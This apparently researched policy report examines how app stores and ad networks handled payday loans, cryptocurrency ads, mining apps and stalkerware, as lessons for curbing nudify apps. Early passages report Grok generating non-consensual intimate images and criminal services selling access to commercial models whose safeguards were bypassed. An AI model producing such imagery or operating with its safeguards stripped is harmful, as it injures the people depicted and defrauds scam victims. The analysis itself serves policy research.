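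Fontana and colleagues sampled 2 million public Grok conversations between February 19 and March 27 and examined about 50,000 in which Grok had produced an image. Using an AI model and human checkers, they found that about 3% of the 50,000, or roughly 1,500, contained non-consensual intimate imagery. Many of the edits put the person in more revealing clothes without showing nudity. Nearly a quarter of the people targeted were private individuals. The sample covers only part of Grok's activity, so the total is larger.

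Because xAI hosted the model, it could change the tool for every user within days. It also chose when to do so, and weeks of abuse passed before it acted. Its incentives resembled those of a wrapper app's operator, so outsiders again looked to the app stores. The Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* reports that critics asked why X and Grok remained available there. AppleWorld.Today's *Apple and Google's app stores continue to host dozens of 'nudify' apps* (2026) reports that Apple threatened to remove Grok but did not.

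IBTimes UK reported that another company with an app in the stores also used Grok to generate images, which the company confirmed to the Tech Transparency Project. An app that can nudify images therefore does not necessarily use an open-weight model. If it uses a hosted model, the model's developer can cut off its access even if the store does not act.

### Misuse that needs no storefront

*An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, Ciancaglini and Sancho's survey of the criminal market at the end of 2025 for the security company Trend Micro, covers unrestricted chatbots, which criminals use to write scam messages or malicious code. Most of the services it examined sold access to mainstream commercial models whose safeguards the sellers had bypassed, rather than to open-weight models. One charged $300 a month for what it called a private model on its own machines, but the evidence suggested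 that it was passing requests to companies such as Google.

Buyers found these services through Telegram channels and the sellers' own websites, so app stores and ad networks had little opportunity to block them. The companies whose models the sellers misused could revoke the sellers' access. Ciancaglini and Sancho noted that uncensored open models were available to download but weaker than the best commercial ones. That comparison is a year old, and open models trail commercial ones by only months, so criminals may now have more reason to switch. If they do, the companies can no longer cut them off, and app stores will be no better able to stop them.

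Voice-cloning fraud depends even less on a storefront. A caller imitates an executive's voice and tells an employee to transfer money, or imitates a relative in distress. The victim installs nothing and sees no ad, and a competent gang with one copy of a speech model can call thousands of people. Removing voice apps from the stores would inconvenience amateurs who clone voices to prank or harass someone. It would probably do little against organized fraud, but this is an untested inference from how the fraud works.

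AI-generated sexual abuse material involving children comes both from easy consumer tools and from open models run at home. Medeiros and colleagues report that nearly 90 schools in 28 countries have dealt with pupils who used nudify tools on classmates since 2023, with at least 600 victims. Those pupils used the same easy tools as everyone else, so store listings and ads matter for them. The US clearinghouse for reports of child exploitation received over 30,000 reports in 2025 of people trying to generate such material from uploaded images or written prompts. A report normally requires a company to see the attempt, so the count misses offenders who run open models at home. For them, the model repository is the more useful control point. According to *Deepfakes on Demand*, Civitai has publicly said it blocked 400 attempts to upload models built for this purpose.

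AI companion apps, which let a user chat with an invented partner, depend on stores and ads about as heavily as nudify apps do. Indicator reported almost 500 of them in the app stores. Researchers examined 30 and found that 14 let users base the companion on a picture of a real person, three let them use a voice recording, and nine could generate explicit images. They also found almost 150 ads on Meta's platforms for making a companion who looked like "someone you know" or "someone you shouldn't." The models behind these apps are mostly unknown, but customers who respond to such ads are unlikely to be running a model on their own computers.

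## What happened when Google banned payday loan ads?

A payday loan is due on the borrower's next payday, usually within two weeks. Many borrowers can't repay on time, so they pay a fee to extend the loan, often several times. The Pew Charitable Trusts, a US research foundation, found that the average borrower spent five months in debt and paid $520 in fees and interest to borrow $375, as Sweet reported in *Google to ban payday lending ads, calling industry 'harmful'* (2016). The annual percentage rate (APR), a loan's cost expressed as a yearly rate, came to 391%. Online lenders charged more, typically around 650%, according to the newsroom Type Investigations.

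Most online lenders got their customers from lead generators, firms that collect would-be borrowers' details through advertising and sell them. Upturn's *Led Astray* (2015), a report from a US group that studies technology and civil rights, follows an invented borrower. She types "need money to pay bills" into a search engine, clicks an ad and fills in a form that asks for her bank account numbers. The marketer who runs that site pays the search engine $10 for her click and sells her application to a larger lead generator for $75. The larger firm immediately auctions it to a lender for $150. Both sellers then resell her details to other companies at lower prices. In the real market, a single application could sell for $200, and lead generators supplied up to 75% of online payday lenders' borrowers.

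Lead generators depended on search ads because a search can reveal that someone needs money that day. In 2015 Upturn searched for phrases such as "need money to pay rent" from internet addresses in Pennsylvania, New York and Vermont, all of which have strict payday lending laws. Lead generators had placed nearly every payday ad that Upturn saw. These ads cost between $4.91 and $12.77 a click, among the highest prices on Google. The research firm AdGooroo counted 4,211 advertisers bidding on 726 payday-related search terms on Google's US desktop site in 2015, according to Marvin (2016), in *Google's ban on payday loans estimated to cost millions*. The four biggest spenders were all lead generators. Google handled about two-thirds of US searches, so it looked like a promising control point.

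### The 60-day and 36% limits

Google already required payday advertisers to obey state law and publish certain details about their loans, and their search ads were supposed to appear only when a user had searched for payday loans or something similar. Upturn found ads that broke each of these rules. State lending laws vary, and lawyers dispute how they apply to online lenders, so software could not reliably judge whether an ad was legal. Upturn suggested that platforms use a cruder rule that software could apply to every ad, either refusing all payday advertising or blocking it in states that restrict the loans. Facebook had already banned ads for payday loans, paycheck advances and similar short-term loans in August 2015.

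Google announced its own category ban on May 11, 2016, in *An update to our AdWords policy on lending products* (Graff, 2016). From July 13, it would refuse ads worldwide for loans due within 60 days. In the United States, it would also refuse ads for loans with an APR of 36% or more. Mortgages, car loans, student loans, business loans and revolving credit, such as credit cards, were exempt.

AdGooroo estimated that the ban cost Google $34.5 million a year in US desktop advertising, only about 0.05% of the company's ad revenue. The ban was also awkward because Google's venture capital arm owned part of an online lender whose starter loan carried an APR of 396%. *Google Banning Advertising by Payday Lenders* (Pressman, 2016) reported that the industry's trade group called the policy "a blanket assessment" that made no attempt to tell good lenders from bad. The description was fair. Google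 had banned the whole category because its earlier, more selective rules had failed.

A program can easily check a web page against the two limits, for instance by comparing a number on the page with 36. But the advertiser writes that number, and most payday advertisers were lead generators, which don't set the terms of the loans.

### Fourteen months of enforcement

Google began enforcing its ban on payday loan ads a week after the planned date of July 13, according to Marvin in *Google's ban on payday & high-interest loan ads going into effect now*. It stopped accepting new ads and said it would remove existing ones over several weeks. The policy covered lead generators by name, along with anyone else who connected borrowers with lenders, and it required US advertisers to display their maximum APR.

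At first the ban seemed to work. On August 3, the editor of a trade news site, who had been running the same searches since July, tried several browsers and found no ads from payday lenders (Search Engine Roundtable, *Google AdWords Finally Drops Payday Loan & High Interest Loan Ads*, 2016).

By autumn, payday loan ads again filled the available slots on phones and computers. Marvin found this after spending a month looking at dozens of them for Search Engine Land's *Why are payday loan ads still showing on Google after the ban?* Google told her that it had rejected over three million ads before they entered the auction that decides which ads appear, and had acted against thousands of advertisers' accounts. The Intercept made the same complaint on October 7 in *Google Said It Would Ban All Payday Loan Ads. It Didn't* (2016).

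The day after her article appeared, Marvin posted screenshots showing far fewer payday ads than the day before, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AdWords Drop Of More Payday Loan Ads* (2016). The timing suggests that Google was responding to the press, though the screenshots show only one person's searches.

Google's *How we fought bad ads, sites and scammers in 2016* (January 2017) reported that the company had disabled more than five million payday loan ads in six months and acted against 8,000 sites that promoted the loans. These figures suggest that advertisers kept trying hard to place the ads, but without a count of the ads that got through, they don't show the enforcement rate. If Google counted ads the same way in October and January, it blocked roughly two million more after the ban was well established.

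American Banker, a trade newspaper, repeated the check in 2017. Its article *Payday lenders are finding ways around Google's ad ban* reported numerous payday ads, often on the first page of results. When the newspaper sent Google screenshots in late September, the company agreed that the ads broke its policy and removed them.

Some of those ads should have been easy to catch. In the ban's second year, Google was still missing ads whose landing pages (the pages that open when a user clicks an ad) plainly stated rates that broke the rule. One of the top results for "payday loan online" was an ad from a lender whose landing page listed APRs of 206% to 425%. A lead generator's landing page gave a range that ran up to 2,290%.

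### Compliant pages, costly loans

Of the dozens of ads that Marvin examined in 2016, only one led to a page with terms that plainly broke the limits. Nearly all the others came from brokers, or lead generators, which did not make the loans themselves. A broker could advertise a "representative" APR of 5.99% to 35.99% and a minimum term of 61 days, then add in small print that the lender might offer something different. Marvin asked one large loan marketplace by phone whether its offers could exceed the advertised 35.99%. The representative said they shouldn't but could, because the lenders set the rates.

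One broker's site showed a 5.99% rate in its loan calculator to visitors who came from a Google ad and 6.30% to those from an ordinary search result or from Bing. The difference is trivial, but it indicates that the operator was tailoring the page to Google's rule.

American Banker found that licensed lenders had another way to keep advertising. A person who had kept notes of a conversation with Google officials told the newspaper that Google checked the ad and the landing page, and did not object to high-cost loans elsewhere on the site. ACE Cash Express, a chain with more than 950 shops, sent people who clicked its ad to an altered version of its home page that did not mention payday loans. Clicking "Learn More" there led to a page offering them. Unlike with cloaking, a reviewer and a customer would see the same landing page, and the practice may not have broken the policy as Google applied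 it. An ad network that wants to exclude nudify apps must also decide how many clicks to follow when it reviews an ad.

Other advertisers avoided landing pages. Marvin found an ad headed "PayDay Loans Over Phone" that gave only a number to call, which reached a large online lender, CashNetUSA. An advertising executive told American Banker that a small operator might run ads for a couple of weeks until Google blocked its site, then return with a new web address and another credit card.

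Google had done much better with online pharmacies, at least by its own account. It required them to hold a certificate from the National Association of Boards of Pharmacy, and it reported that the certificate and other checks had cut ads from unlicensed pharmacies by 99.9%, according to Upturn. A plausible explanation is that an outside body examined each pharmacy before its ads could run, whereas with loans Google largely relied on what advertisers wrote about themselves. Upturn had mentioned certification as an option for payday lenders but warned that it would need costly human review.

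### Did people borrow less?

Nobody appears to have published a study comparing payday borrowing before and after Google's ban. The evidence on borrowing comes from one lender's accounts and studies of other interventions.

Enova, which owns CashNetUSA, issued $516.1 million in loans and other financing in the second quarter of 2016, 16.2% more than a year earlier (Enova, 2016). In the third quarter, when the ban took effect, it reported $581.7 million, up 7.6% from a year earlier. Chief executive David Fisher attributed the slower growth to a deliberate cut in marketing, which Enova made because new customers were arriving so fast that the upfront costs threatened the quarter's profit. He told investors that Google's ads had brought in only a small percentage of new customers and that the ban had had no material effect.

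Enova is not representative of the whole market. It was large, it already advertised by post and on television, and its totals include loans to British borrowers and American small businesses. Lines of credit, a type of revolving loan, made up 46% of its US subprime consumer lending, and Google's exemption for revolving credit may have covered them. Marvin also found CashNetUSA among the companies still advertising on Google that autumn. Lead generators that relied on search ads could have fared much worse, but none of them published comparable accounts.

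In February 2010, before the payday loan ban, Google barred pharmacies not approved by the National Association of Boards of Pharmacy from its paid search results, though they could still appear in the unpaid, or organic, results. Chesnes, Dai and Jin (2014), in *Banning Foreign Pharmacies from Sponsored Search*, studied that ban using data on clicks from the major search engines from 2008 to 2012, with health sites that were not pharmacies as the comparison group.

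Total clicks on the banned pharmacies fell. Those certified by another body, many of them Canadian, regained some of the lost clicks through organic search results. Pharmacies with no certificate recovered much less. Chesnes and colleagues suggest that some customers were willing to look further for a pharmacy they trusted, while publicity about the ban may have scared them away from uncertified ones.

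If borrowers behaved like the pharmacy customers, established lenders would have kept many of their customers after the payday ban and obscure ones would have lost theirs. This is a guess, and it may not hold because payday lenders could still buy ads on Bing. Other search engines had copied the pharmacy ban soon after Google introduced it, which left customers few places to see those ads.

There is also some evidence that closing lenders reduces borrowing. *Payday borrowing and household outcomes* (Baugh, 2015) examined bank records from over ten thousand online borrowers after a 2013 US government campaign shut dozens of unlicensed lenders by pressuring banks. People whose lender had closed later borrowed less than comparable people whose lender had not, so they did not fully replace the lost loans. An ad ban is a weaker measure, because it leaves the lender open and existing customers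 know where to find it.

### The channels that stayed open

Google's policy covered only paid ads, so a user who searched for a payday loan could still reach lenders through the organic results, as the law firm Manatt noted when Google announced the ban. Users could also reach lenders through Google Maps listings. When Marvin searched for payday loans in Maine, the first page showed three local businesses, two of which looked fake. One listing led her to a website with a phone number that connected her to CashNetUSA, which has no local branch and lends only online. The agent said he didn't know why the listing existed.

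Yahoo, Bing, radio and television continued to accept payday ads. On Bing, Marvin found lenders run by Native American tribes that disclosed APRs from over 471% to over 841% in the small print. According to Upturn, payday companies had spent $277 million on broadcast ads in the year to May 2013, and most of it came from a single lead generator. The largest firms therefore already knew how to reach customers without Google.

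High-street shops, meanwhile, made about two-thirds of payday loans, a Pew researcher told Sweet. Type Investigations put the online share somewhat higher, at nearly 40% of lending. Those figures allow a rough estimate of the ban's coverage. Take online loans as between 33% and 40% of the total, suppose that lead generators supplied 75% of them, and suppose that they found all those borrowers through search ads, two-thirds of them on Google:

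0.33 × 0.75 × 0.67 ≈ 17%, or 0.40 × 0.75 × 0.67 ≈ 20%

On these generous assumptions, lead generators' Google ads led to at most a fifth of payday loans. The estimate leaves out ads that lenders placed themselves, but it assumes that no lead generator used television, email or social media. Even a perfectly enforced ban would not have affected most payday lending.

How much business moved into these other channels is unknown. The only documented shift in spending is by Enova, which told investors in July 2016 that it would spend modestly more on direct mail and television as a precaution. In October it confirmed that it had done so before cutting its marketing back. Aaron Rieke of Upturn, who had worked with Google on the policy, never expected the ban to be enough. In *Google was right to get tough on payday loan ads*, he pointed to the shops and the broadcast ads and argued that dealing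 with lending was a job for lawmakers. A decade after the ban, CashNetUSA still charged APRs of 229% to 299%, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC 2026).

### Loan apps on Google Play

Lending also moved onto phones, where Google controls the store as well as the ads. In 2019 Google Play adopted the 36% limit for personal loan apps in the United States. Regulators elsewhere worried as much about how lenders collected debts. Loan apps in several Asian and African countries copied contacts, messages or photos from borrowers' phones. When borrowers fell behind, collectors threatened them and sent shaming messages to their relatives and friends. Reports have linked this harassment to suicides in India, Pakistan and the Philippines.

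Google responded by barring loan apps from requesting any of eight Android permissions, including those for contacts, photos and precise location. In seven countries, among them India, Kenya and Nigeria, developers must also prove that they hold a license. Every Android app contains a file listing the permissions it requests, so Google can check the permissions rule automatically, without running the app or judging the lender's honesty.

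*The Cost of Convenience* (Akanji, Egele and Stringhini, 2026) checked whether Google did so. The study used national regulators' lists of approved lenders in five countries, collected the matching apps from Google Play, and compared each app's permissions with the eight that Google forbids.

| Country | Approved apps | Apps breaking Google's permission rule | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 52 | 26 | 50% |
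| Kenya | 32 | 15 | 47% |
| Nigeria | 191 | 69 | 36% |
| Pakistan | 11 | 9 | 82% |
| Philippines | 56 | 28 | 50% |
| All five | 342 | 147 | 43% |

Like other outside audits, this one can't measure the store's enforcement rate. But every app in the table had passed review by both a regulator and Google Play, and the offending apps together had over 300 million installations. The researchers concluded that Google relied mostly on developers' own declarations and on complaints.

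Requesting a permission does not prove that an app misuses it, so Akanji and colleagues also ran some of the apps. They took 166 whose code could send sensitive data off the phone and managed to start 148. As soon as the user granted the permissions, 37 sent such data, before the user had registered or asked for a loan. Most of these sent the phone's location, and six sent several kinds of data, such as contacts and text messages.

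Google forbids loan apps to read the contact list, but some developers could use the call log as a substitute, which Google allows and which shows whom a borrower talks to most. Nigeria forbids both, yet 23 approved apps there requested the call log without breaking Google's rules. Across the five countries, another 104 apps requested none of the eight permissions Google bans but did request others that at least one national regulator had banned. Akanji and colleagues urged Google to add those permissions to its list.

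Google removed 93 (37%) of the 251 apps reported to it and continued investigating the rest. As with the payday ads in 2017, it acted after outsiders sent it a list of offenders it could have found itself.

Of 92 apps that regulators had struck off or put on a watchlist, 48% broke Google's permission rule, barely more than among approved apps, so removal by a regulator is not a reliable sign of this abuse. In Pakistan, the approved apps did worse than the banned ones. The most likely explanation is that regulators were checking licenses and paperwork rather than the apps' code.

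Borrowers can also sideload loan apps from lenders' websites, social media links and independent download sites. Akanji and colleagues obtained banned apps from independent download sites, so the apps were still available after losing their Google Play listings, though the study did not measure how many borrowers still installed them. The study also does not cover India or Thailand. Neither country had a public register of approved or banned loan apps in July 2025, so outsiders had no official list to check the store against.

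## What happened when platforms banned cryptocurrency ads and mining apps?

Reviewers could apply Google's payday loan rule by checking two numbers, the loan's term and its APR. They had no test as simple for ads promoting cryptocurrency, digital money such as bitcoin that no central bank issues. Startups were raising billions of dollars through initial coin offerings (ICOs), in which a company sells newly created digital tokens to the public, and an ad for a fraudulent offering could look exactly like an ad for an honest one. Between January and March 2018, Facebook, Google and Twitter announced that they would refuse most cryptocurrency ads. Facebook began readmitting some advertisers before the end of June.

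### Three bans in eight weeks

Facebook was the first to act, on January 30, banning ads for financial products "frequently associated with misleading or deceptive promotional practices". It named cryptocurrency, ICOs and binary options, which are all-or-nothing bets on a price. Its examples of forbidden ads included "Use your retirement funds to buy Bitcoin!" (SecurityBrief UK). Facebook made the rule "intentionally broad" because it was still working out which ads were deceptive, according to *Facebook Is Banning All Ads Promoting Cryptocurrencies* (Davies, 2018). In its notice, the company conceded that it might not catch every ad and asked users to report any they saw (Marketing Dive).

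Google announced its ban on March 14 and set it to begin in June. Scott Spencer, who was in charge of ad safety, listed it among new rules on "unregulated or speculative financial products" in *An advertising ecosystem that works for everyone* (Spencer, 2018). Google's formal notice, *Financial Services* (2018), covered ICOs, exchanges (where people buy and sell coins), wallets (which hold the secret keys that control the coins) and trading advice. It also barred affiliates and aggregators, sites that earn money by referring customers to sellers. Google's payday loan rule had left a loophole for these sites.

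In the same notice, Google let firms advertise contracts for difference, another way of betting on prices, in certain countries if they held a license from the financial regulator of each country they targeted. Google was therefore already using a license test for other risky investments when it banned cryptocurrency ads.

Twitter followed on March 26 by banning ads for ICOs and other token sales, saying that fraudsters often used cryptocurrency content. Exchanges and wallets could still advertise if they belonged to companies listed on certain major stock markets, and exchanges in Japan had to register with the national financial regulator, according to SiliconANGLE's *Twitter bans most advertising related to cryptocurrencies* (2018). A stock market listing requirement excludes every private company, however honest, but a reviewer can check it quickly.

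### Ads for "BlTC0lN"

Advertisers got past Facebook's filters within days by changing the spelling of banned terms. Matthieu Suiche, who runs a security company, posted a screenshot of an ad for "BlTC0lN", with lowercase Ls in place of the capital Is and a zero in place of the O. Facebook told Vice that it was investigating. *Cryptocurrency businesses find ways around Facebook Ad ban* (Frier, 2018) noted that email spammers had long used the same trick. In April, The Next Web's *Cryptocurrency startups bypass Facebook ad ban with sly marketing tricks* (2018) described an ad for "c-currency". Facebook confirmed that the ad broke its policy, removed it and said that "enforcement may never be perfect". Google, whose own ban had not yet begun, promised to try to anticipate misspellings, according to the World Economic Forum's *Google is banning online ads promoting cryptocurrencies* (2018).

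Each of these reports covers only one or a few ads, so none gives an enforcement rate. Google reported in *Enabling a safe digital advertising ecosystem* (Spencer, 2019) that it removed 2.3 billion ads in 2018, including about 531,000 for bail bonds and nearly 207,000 for ticket resellers. It mentioned cryptocurrency among the areas covered by new policies but didn't say how many cryptocurrency ads it had removed.

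There is also a little evidence that Facebook rejected ads that met its revised rules. BeInCrypto's *Advertisers Fuming After Facebook Inexplicably Rejects Crypto-Related Ads* (2019) reports that the cryptocurrency commentator John Carvalho complained of this in February 2019. A filter that reacts to the word "bitcoin" would block honest companies that spell it correctly and miss dishonest ones that misspell it.

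### Paid posts in place of ads

Token sellers that could not buy ads could instead run bounty campaigns, which reward strangers for promoting a token on social media. *A Dataset of Coordinated Cryptocurrency-Related Social Media Campaigns* (2023) collected about 15,800 such campaigns from one section of an online forum, involving 185,000 participants, 42.1 million tweets and 33.9 million links to Facebook posts. Twitter's rules forbade this kind of coordinated amplification, but ad reviewers could not stop it because the sellers weren't buying ads from Twitter. The dataset shows how large this alternative channel was, but not how much of the activity the ad bans caused, which would require comparing campaigns from before and after the bans.

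The evidence on Telegram is weaker still. Token sellers used its group chats to reach investors, but they also did so before the bans, and no count separates sellers who moved there in 2018 from those already there. The advertising company SmartyAds (2018) responded to the three bans with advice on promoting ICOs without Facebook, Google or Twitter, which at least shows that other firms saw a chance to sell to the refused advertisers. It also reported that ICO ads on Google were getting fewer views months before Google's ban took effect, but it had an interest in saying so because it was selling an alternative.

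### Prices, token sales and fraud

Newspapers used the price of bitcoin to gauge the effect of the bans. It fell 8% to $7,929 after Twitter's announcement, according to the AFP report *Twitter bans crytocurrency ads on fraud fears* (2018). But SiliconANGLE noted that news of Twitter's plan came out on March 18, so traders had already had eight days to react. After Google's announcement, bitcoin only lost an earlier gain of about 2%.

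Facebook's ban coincided with too much other news for anyone to isolate its effect. Digiday's *Reality check* noted that within 24 hours of the ban, a US regulator had subpoenaed two cryptocurrency companies, another had halted an ICO, and South Korea had reported $600 million in cryptocurrency-related crime. Massari, Perchet and colleagues (2018), in *Blockchain Bulletin*, wrote that the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), had reportedly sent dozens of subpoenas and information requests by March 1 in its pursuit of token sellers. If ICOs became rarer that year, the SEC's actions could explain it just as well as ad rules.

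*Understanding the Social Factors Affecting the Cryptocurrency Market* (2019), a small study, matched four months of top news stories to the largest rises and falls in cryptocurrency prices, then checked some of the results against Twitter posts. It found little correlation between news of cryptocurrency bans and prices. This is limited evidence because the study did not isolate advertising bans and, by starting from the days when prices moved most, left out bans reported on other days.

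The price of bitcoin is a poor measure of the bans' effect, because the platforms were trying to protect users from fraud. A ban could prevent many people from losing their savings without moving the price. A better measure would compare losses to fraudulent offerings that victims found through ads with losses through channels that still accepted the ads. No study appears to have made this comparison. *Regulatory Migration to Europe* (2026) examines the relocation of ICOs after US securities enforcement, not after the ad bans.

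Tearsheet's *Reality check* predicted in 2018 that Facebook's ban would have little or no effect on ICOs, because payday lenders had found other places to advertise. Brave New Coin, a trade publication, later called the ban "inconsequential" to the wider industry. Neither judgment was based on a measurement, and the ban could have hurt the industry's worst advertisers without harming the industry as a whole.

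### From a ban to a license

On June 26, 2018, Facebook narrowed its ban and began accepting cryptocurrency ads from advertisers it had approved in advance. Under *Updates to Our Prohibited Financial Products and Services Policy* (Leathern), applicants had to list any licenses they held, say whether they traded on a stock exchange, and supply other public background on their business. Ads for ICOs and binary options stayed banned. In May 2019 Facebook stopped requiring approval for ads about industry news, education and events, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit.

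In December 2021 Meta, formerly Facebook, stopped using a mix of signals to decide which cryptocurrency advertisers to allow and required only an eligible license. Search Engine Journal reported that Meta attributed the change to governments setting clearer rules for the industry. Google had moved in the same direction, readmitting regulated exchanges from late 2018 and revising its policy again in 2021.

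When a platform requires a license, its reviewers can check a record that someone else keeps instead of judging the ad's wording. An advertiser can evade a content rule by respelling "bitcoin", but that won't get it a license. Getting a license also takes time and money, so a company that loses one can't replace it as easily as a web address or a credit card. The platform no longer has to decide which cryptocurrency businesses are honest, which Facebook admitted in January 2018 that it could not yet do.

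But the license check only covers advertisers who apply. In 2022 The Markup found Facebook ads for fake cryptocurrencies that used the names of large technology companies, and judged that the ads were unlikely to have met Meta's standards. Scammers who disguise their product never submit a license, so the platform still has to catch them with the sort of filter that missed "BlTC0lN". The change probably helped honest companies, which could advertise again, more than it helped scam victims. A license also applies to the company rather than its software, as the regulator-approved loan apps on Google Play had shown.

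Google (*Cryptocurrencies and related products*), Meta (*Cryptocurrency products and services*) and X, formerly Twitter (*Financial products and services*), now have similar rules for cryptocurrency ads. Meta lists its outright bans in *Prohibited Financial Products and Services*.

| Platform | Banned outright | Allowed with a license and the platform's approval |
|---|---|---|
| Google | ICOs, cryptocurrency loans, trading signals, comparison sites | Exchanges, software wallets |
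| Meta | ICOs | Trading platforms, services for swapping coins or earning a return on them |
| X | ICOs, mining hardware and software | Exchanges, wallets, cryptocurrency cash machines |

Google accepts ads for cryptocurrency exchanges and wallets only in the countries on its list, and it names the license it accepts in each. In the United States, an exchange must register with the Treasury's financial crimes unit and with a state as a money transmitter, unless it is a chartered bank. In the United Kingdom, it must register with the Financial Conduct Authority. In France, a national registration used to be enough, but since July 2026 Google has accepted only an authorization under MiCA, the EU's cryptocurrency law, according to *Updates to Cryptocurrency Advertising Policy in France (July 2026)*. PPC Land (2026) reported that the same test would apply in Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein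 from August.

### Why nudify tools have no such exit

Platforms could allow cryptocurrency ads again because governments had begun to issue credentials that platforms could check. Twitter's original ban, for example, let exchanges advertise in Japan if they were registered with the government, while elsewhere it still relied on stock market listings.

Nudify apps have no equivalent of a cryptocurrency exchange's license, and it is hard to see what one would certify. A regulator can examine an exchange's finances and managers once and then supervise it. Whether a nudified image is abusive depends on whether the person in the photo agreed, so an app that passed inspection could still produce an abusive image from the next customer's upload. Legitimate exchanges also had lawful customers and a reason to lobby for readmission, while few buyers of nudify tools have a use for them that a platform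 would want to defend.

ICOs are a closer comparison. Google, Meta and X still refuse ICO ads eight years after the first bans, although all three accept ads for exchanges again. The platforms don't give a reason in their policies, but a plausible one is that an ICO may be over within weeks, while an exchange is a continuing business that a regulator can supervise.

A certificate could make more sense for dual-use apps such as face-swap tools and photo editors. An outside laboratory could test whether an app refuses to produce nudity, much as the pharmacy board examined each pharmacy before Google accepted its ads. The laboratory could withdraw the certificate if the app failed a later test. Honest developers could then show that a general ban on undressing tools should not cover them.

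### Mining on the phone

Some apps earned money by mining, which means using a device's processor for the calculations that generate new coins. In June 2018 Apple banned apps from mining "unless the processing is performed off device", as Fortune's *Apple Bans Cryptocurrency Mining From Its iOS and Mac App Stores* (2018) reported. Apple also forbade apps, and the ads displayed inside them, from running unrelated background processes such as mining. Google Play adopted its own mining rule that July.

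Mining drains a phone's battery and earns little, so Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Apple updates App Store guidelines to ban cryptomining apps* (2018) interpreted the rule as aimed mostly at apps that mined in the background, possibly without the user's knowledge. A Mac app called Calendar 2 had recently offered its premium features free to users who let it mine the cryptocurrency Monero. A bug kept the miner running indefinitely, and the app disappeared from Apple's store for a few days, according to AppleInsider's *Apple bans cryptocurrency mining on the iPhone and iPad* (2018). Apple's June rule applied even where the user had agreed to the mining, as SiliconANGLE's *Apple bans cryptomining in all iOS mobile apps* (2018) pointed out. Reviewers therefore did not need to determine whether users understood what they had agreed to.

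Apple's new rules also restricted wallet apps to developers enrolled as organizations, and exchange apps to approved exchanges. These rules are relevant to fake wallet apps, which imitate a real wallet to trick people into handing over the keys to their money. Enrollment gives Apple a business to pursue if something goes wrong, but a thief can enroll a company, and enrollment doesn't show what the app does with a user's keys. To find that out, a reviewer would have to watch where the app sends the keys after someone enters them, which is much harder than checking the developer's status.

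Mining is easier to test for. A reviewer can run an app and watch the processor, regardless of the app's name and description. A calendar app that keeps the processor at full load is suspicious. An app could still wait until after the review to start mining, and neither company's rule came with figures on how many apps it caught. The ban also cost sellers little, since phones mine so poorly. If mining apps largely disappeared, this would be weak evidence that a store could get rid of nudify apps, which make their sellers substantial money.

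Stores could apply Apple's approach to consent by banning every app that undresses the person in an uploaded photo, whether or not that person agreed. Reviewers could check by uploading a picture of an invented person. But Apple's mining rule covers only mining on the phone, where a reviewer can observe it. If an app processes photos in the cloud, its operator can refuse to produce nude images during review and start producing them the day after approval, without changing anything on the phone. To catch that, a store would have to keep repeating the test after approval, from accounts that the operator can't recognize as the store's.

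## What happened when Google banned stalkerware?

Stalkerware has more in common with nudify apps than payday loans or cryptocurrency do. The customer isn't the person harmed. A borrower misled by a loan ad can complain to the platform that ran it, but someone who buys software to read a partner's messages gets what they paid for, and the partner may never find out. Many of the apps are also dual-use. Sellers don't need an app store either, because they can offer the app on their own website, and the buyer needs only a short time alone with the other person's phone to install it.

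Most of the evidence concerns Android, Google's phone operating system, because it allows sideloading. Google also runs Android's main app store and sells the ads beside its own search results, so one company could act against stalkerware in the store, in advertising and on the phone itself.

### Rules for the store and for ads

In October 2018 Google (2018) announced its first relevant rule, though it was not aimed at stalkerware. On Google Play, only the app a user had chosen for calls or texts could read the phone's call log or text messages. Other developers could apply for an exception, and the following January Bankhead (2019), in *Reminder SMS/Call Log Policy Changes*, warned that Google would remove apps that requested this access without filing the form. The rule also affected legitimate apps. One popular automation app won an exception, but a long-established anti-theft app did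 not, and its developer decided to remove the affected functions, according to Slashdot's *Google's New SMS and Call Permission Policy is Crippling Apps*, which quotes the news site Android Police.

Google Play already barred apps that "secretly monitor or harm users". In July 2019 the security company Avast reported seven apps made for spying on employees, partners and children, and Google soon removed them (Harding, 2019, *These 7 Apps Are Android Stalkerware*).

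The ad ban took effect on August 11, 2020. Under Google's *Update to Enabling Dishonest Behavior policy (August 2020)* (2020), advertisers could no longer promote anything marketed "with the express purpose of tracking or monitoring another person" without authorization. The rule exempted private investigators and products for parents monitoring underage children. Google also promised to warn advertisers at least seven days before suspending an account. A Google spokesperson told CyberScoop that its ad rules had always covered partner spyware, so the ban may have changed the wording of the rules more than Google's practice.

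The store ban followed on October 1. Google's *Developer Program Policy* (2020) allows surveillance apps only if they are designed and marketed exclusively for parents or for companies managing their own devices. These apps must not be presented as spying tools or hide what they do. They must show a constant notification and a recognizable icon, and must not link to a version outside the store that breaks the rules. Developers must also include a flag in the app's code that identifies it as a monitoring tool. Google Play Protect, the scanner built into most Android phones, uses the flag to tell permitted apps from stalkerware.

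An early version of the policy, quoted in Security Magazine, would have let a user track a spouse as long as the phone displayed a notification. The current policy forbids this even if the spouse knows and agrees, so reviewers don't have to establish consent, just as they don't under Apple's mining rule. They still can't see whether the person carrying the phone is a child or a spouse. Privacy International's *Stalkerware won't disappear with a notification* objected that the exempt apps were technically identical to stalkerware. Google had banned a way of marketing and presenting these apps, and sellers could change the marketing and presentation while keeping the surveillance functions.

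### Four products, 82 versions

*Catch Me If You Scan* (Vijay, Saavedra and Hutchings, 2025) traced how sellers responded. The researchers collected 82 versions of apps from four product families, released between 2012 and 2025. A family covered everything that one developer sold, including trial versions and renamed copies. Seventy-five were official releases, and seven came from sites that distribute modified apps. The researchers turned the apps back into readable code, ran them on test phones, and compared releases from just before and just after each change in Google's rules.

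| Product family | Official versions | Response to the 2018 limits on call logs and texts | Response to the 2020 store ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-theft app | 21 | Left Google Play in 2019 and returned in 2023 without these functions | Store version never carried the flag |
| Remote-camera app | 22 | Never needed the access | Left Google Play in late 2021; its store replacement never carried the flag |
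| Parental-control app and a more powerful sister product | 22 | Store app gave up the access in December 2019; sister product kept it | Store app added the flag in June 2023; sister product never did |
| App sold openly for spying on partners, never on Google Play | 10 | None | None |

The anti-theft app is the clearest case of what the researchers call feature stripping. Its store version can't read texts or call logs, but the developer's website still offers versions that can. The store version takes a photograph only after someone fails to unlock the phone, which is useful for catching a thief. The sideloaded version can take one secretly on remote command. It can also read what other apps display on the screen, whereas the store version reads only its own buttons and text.

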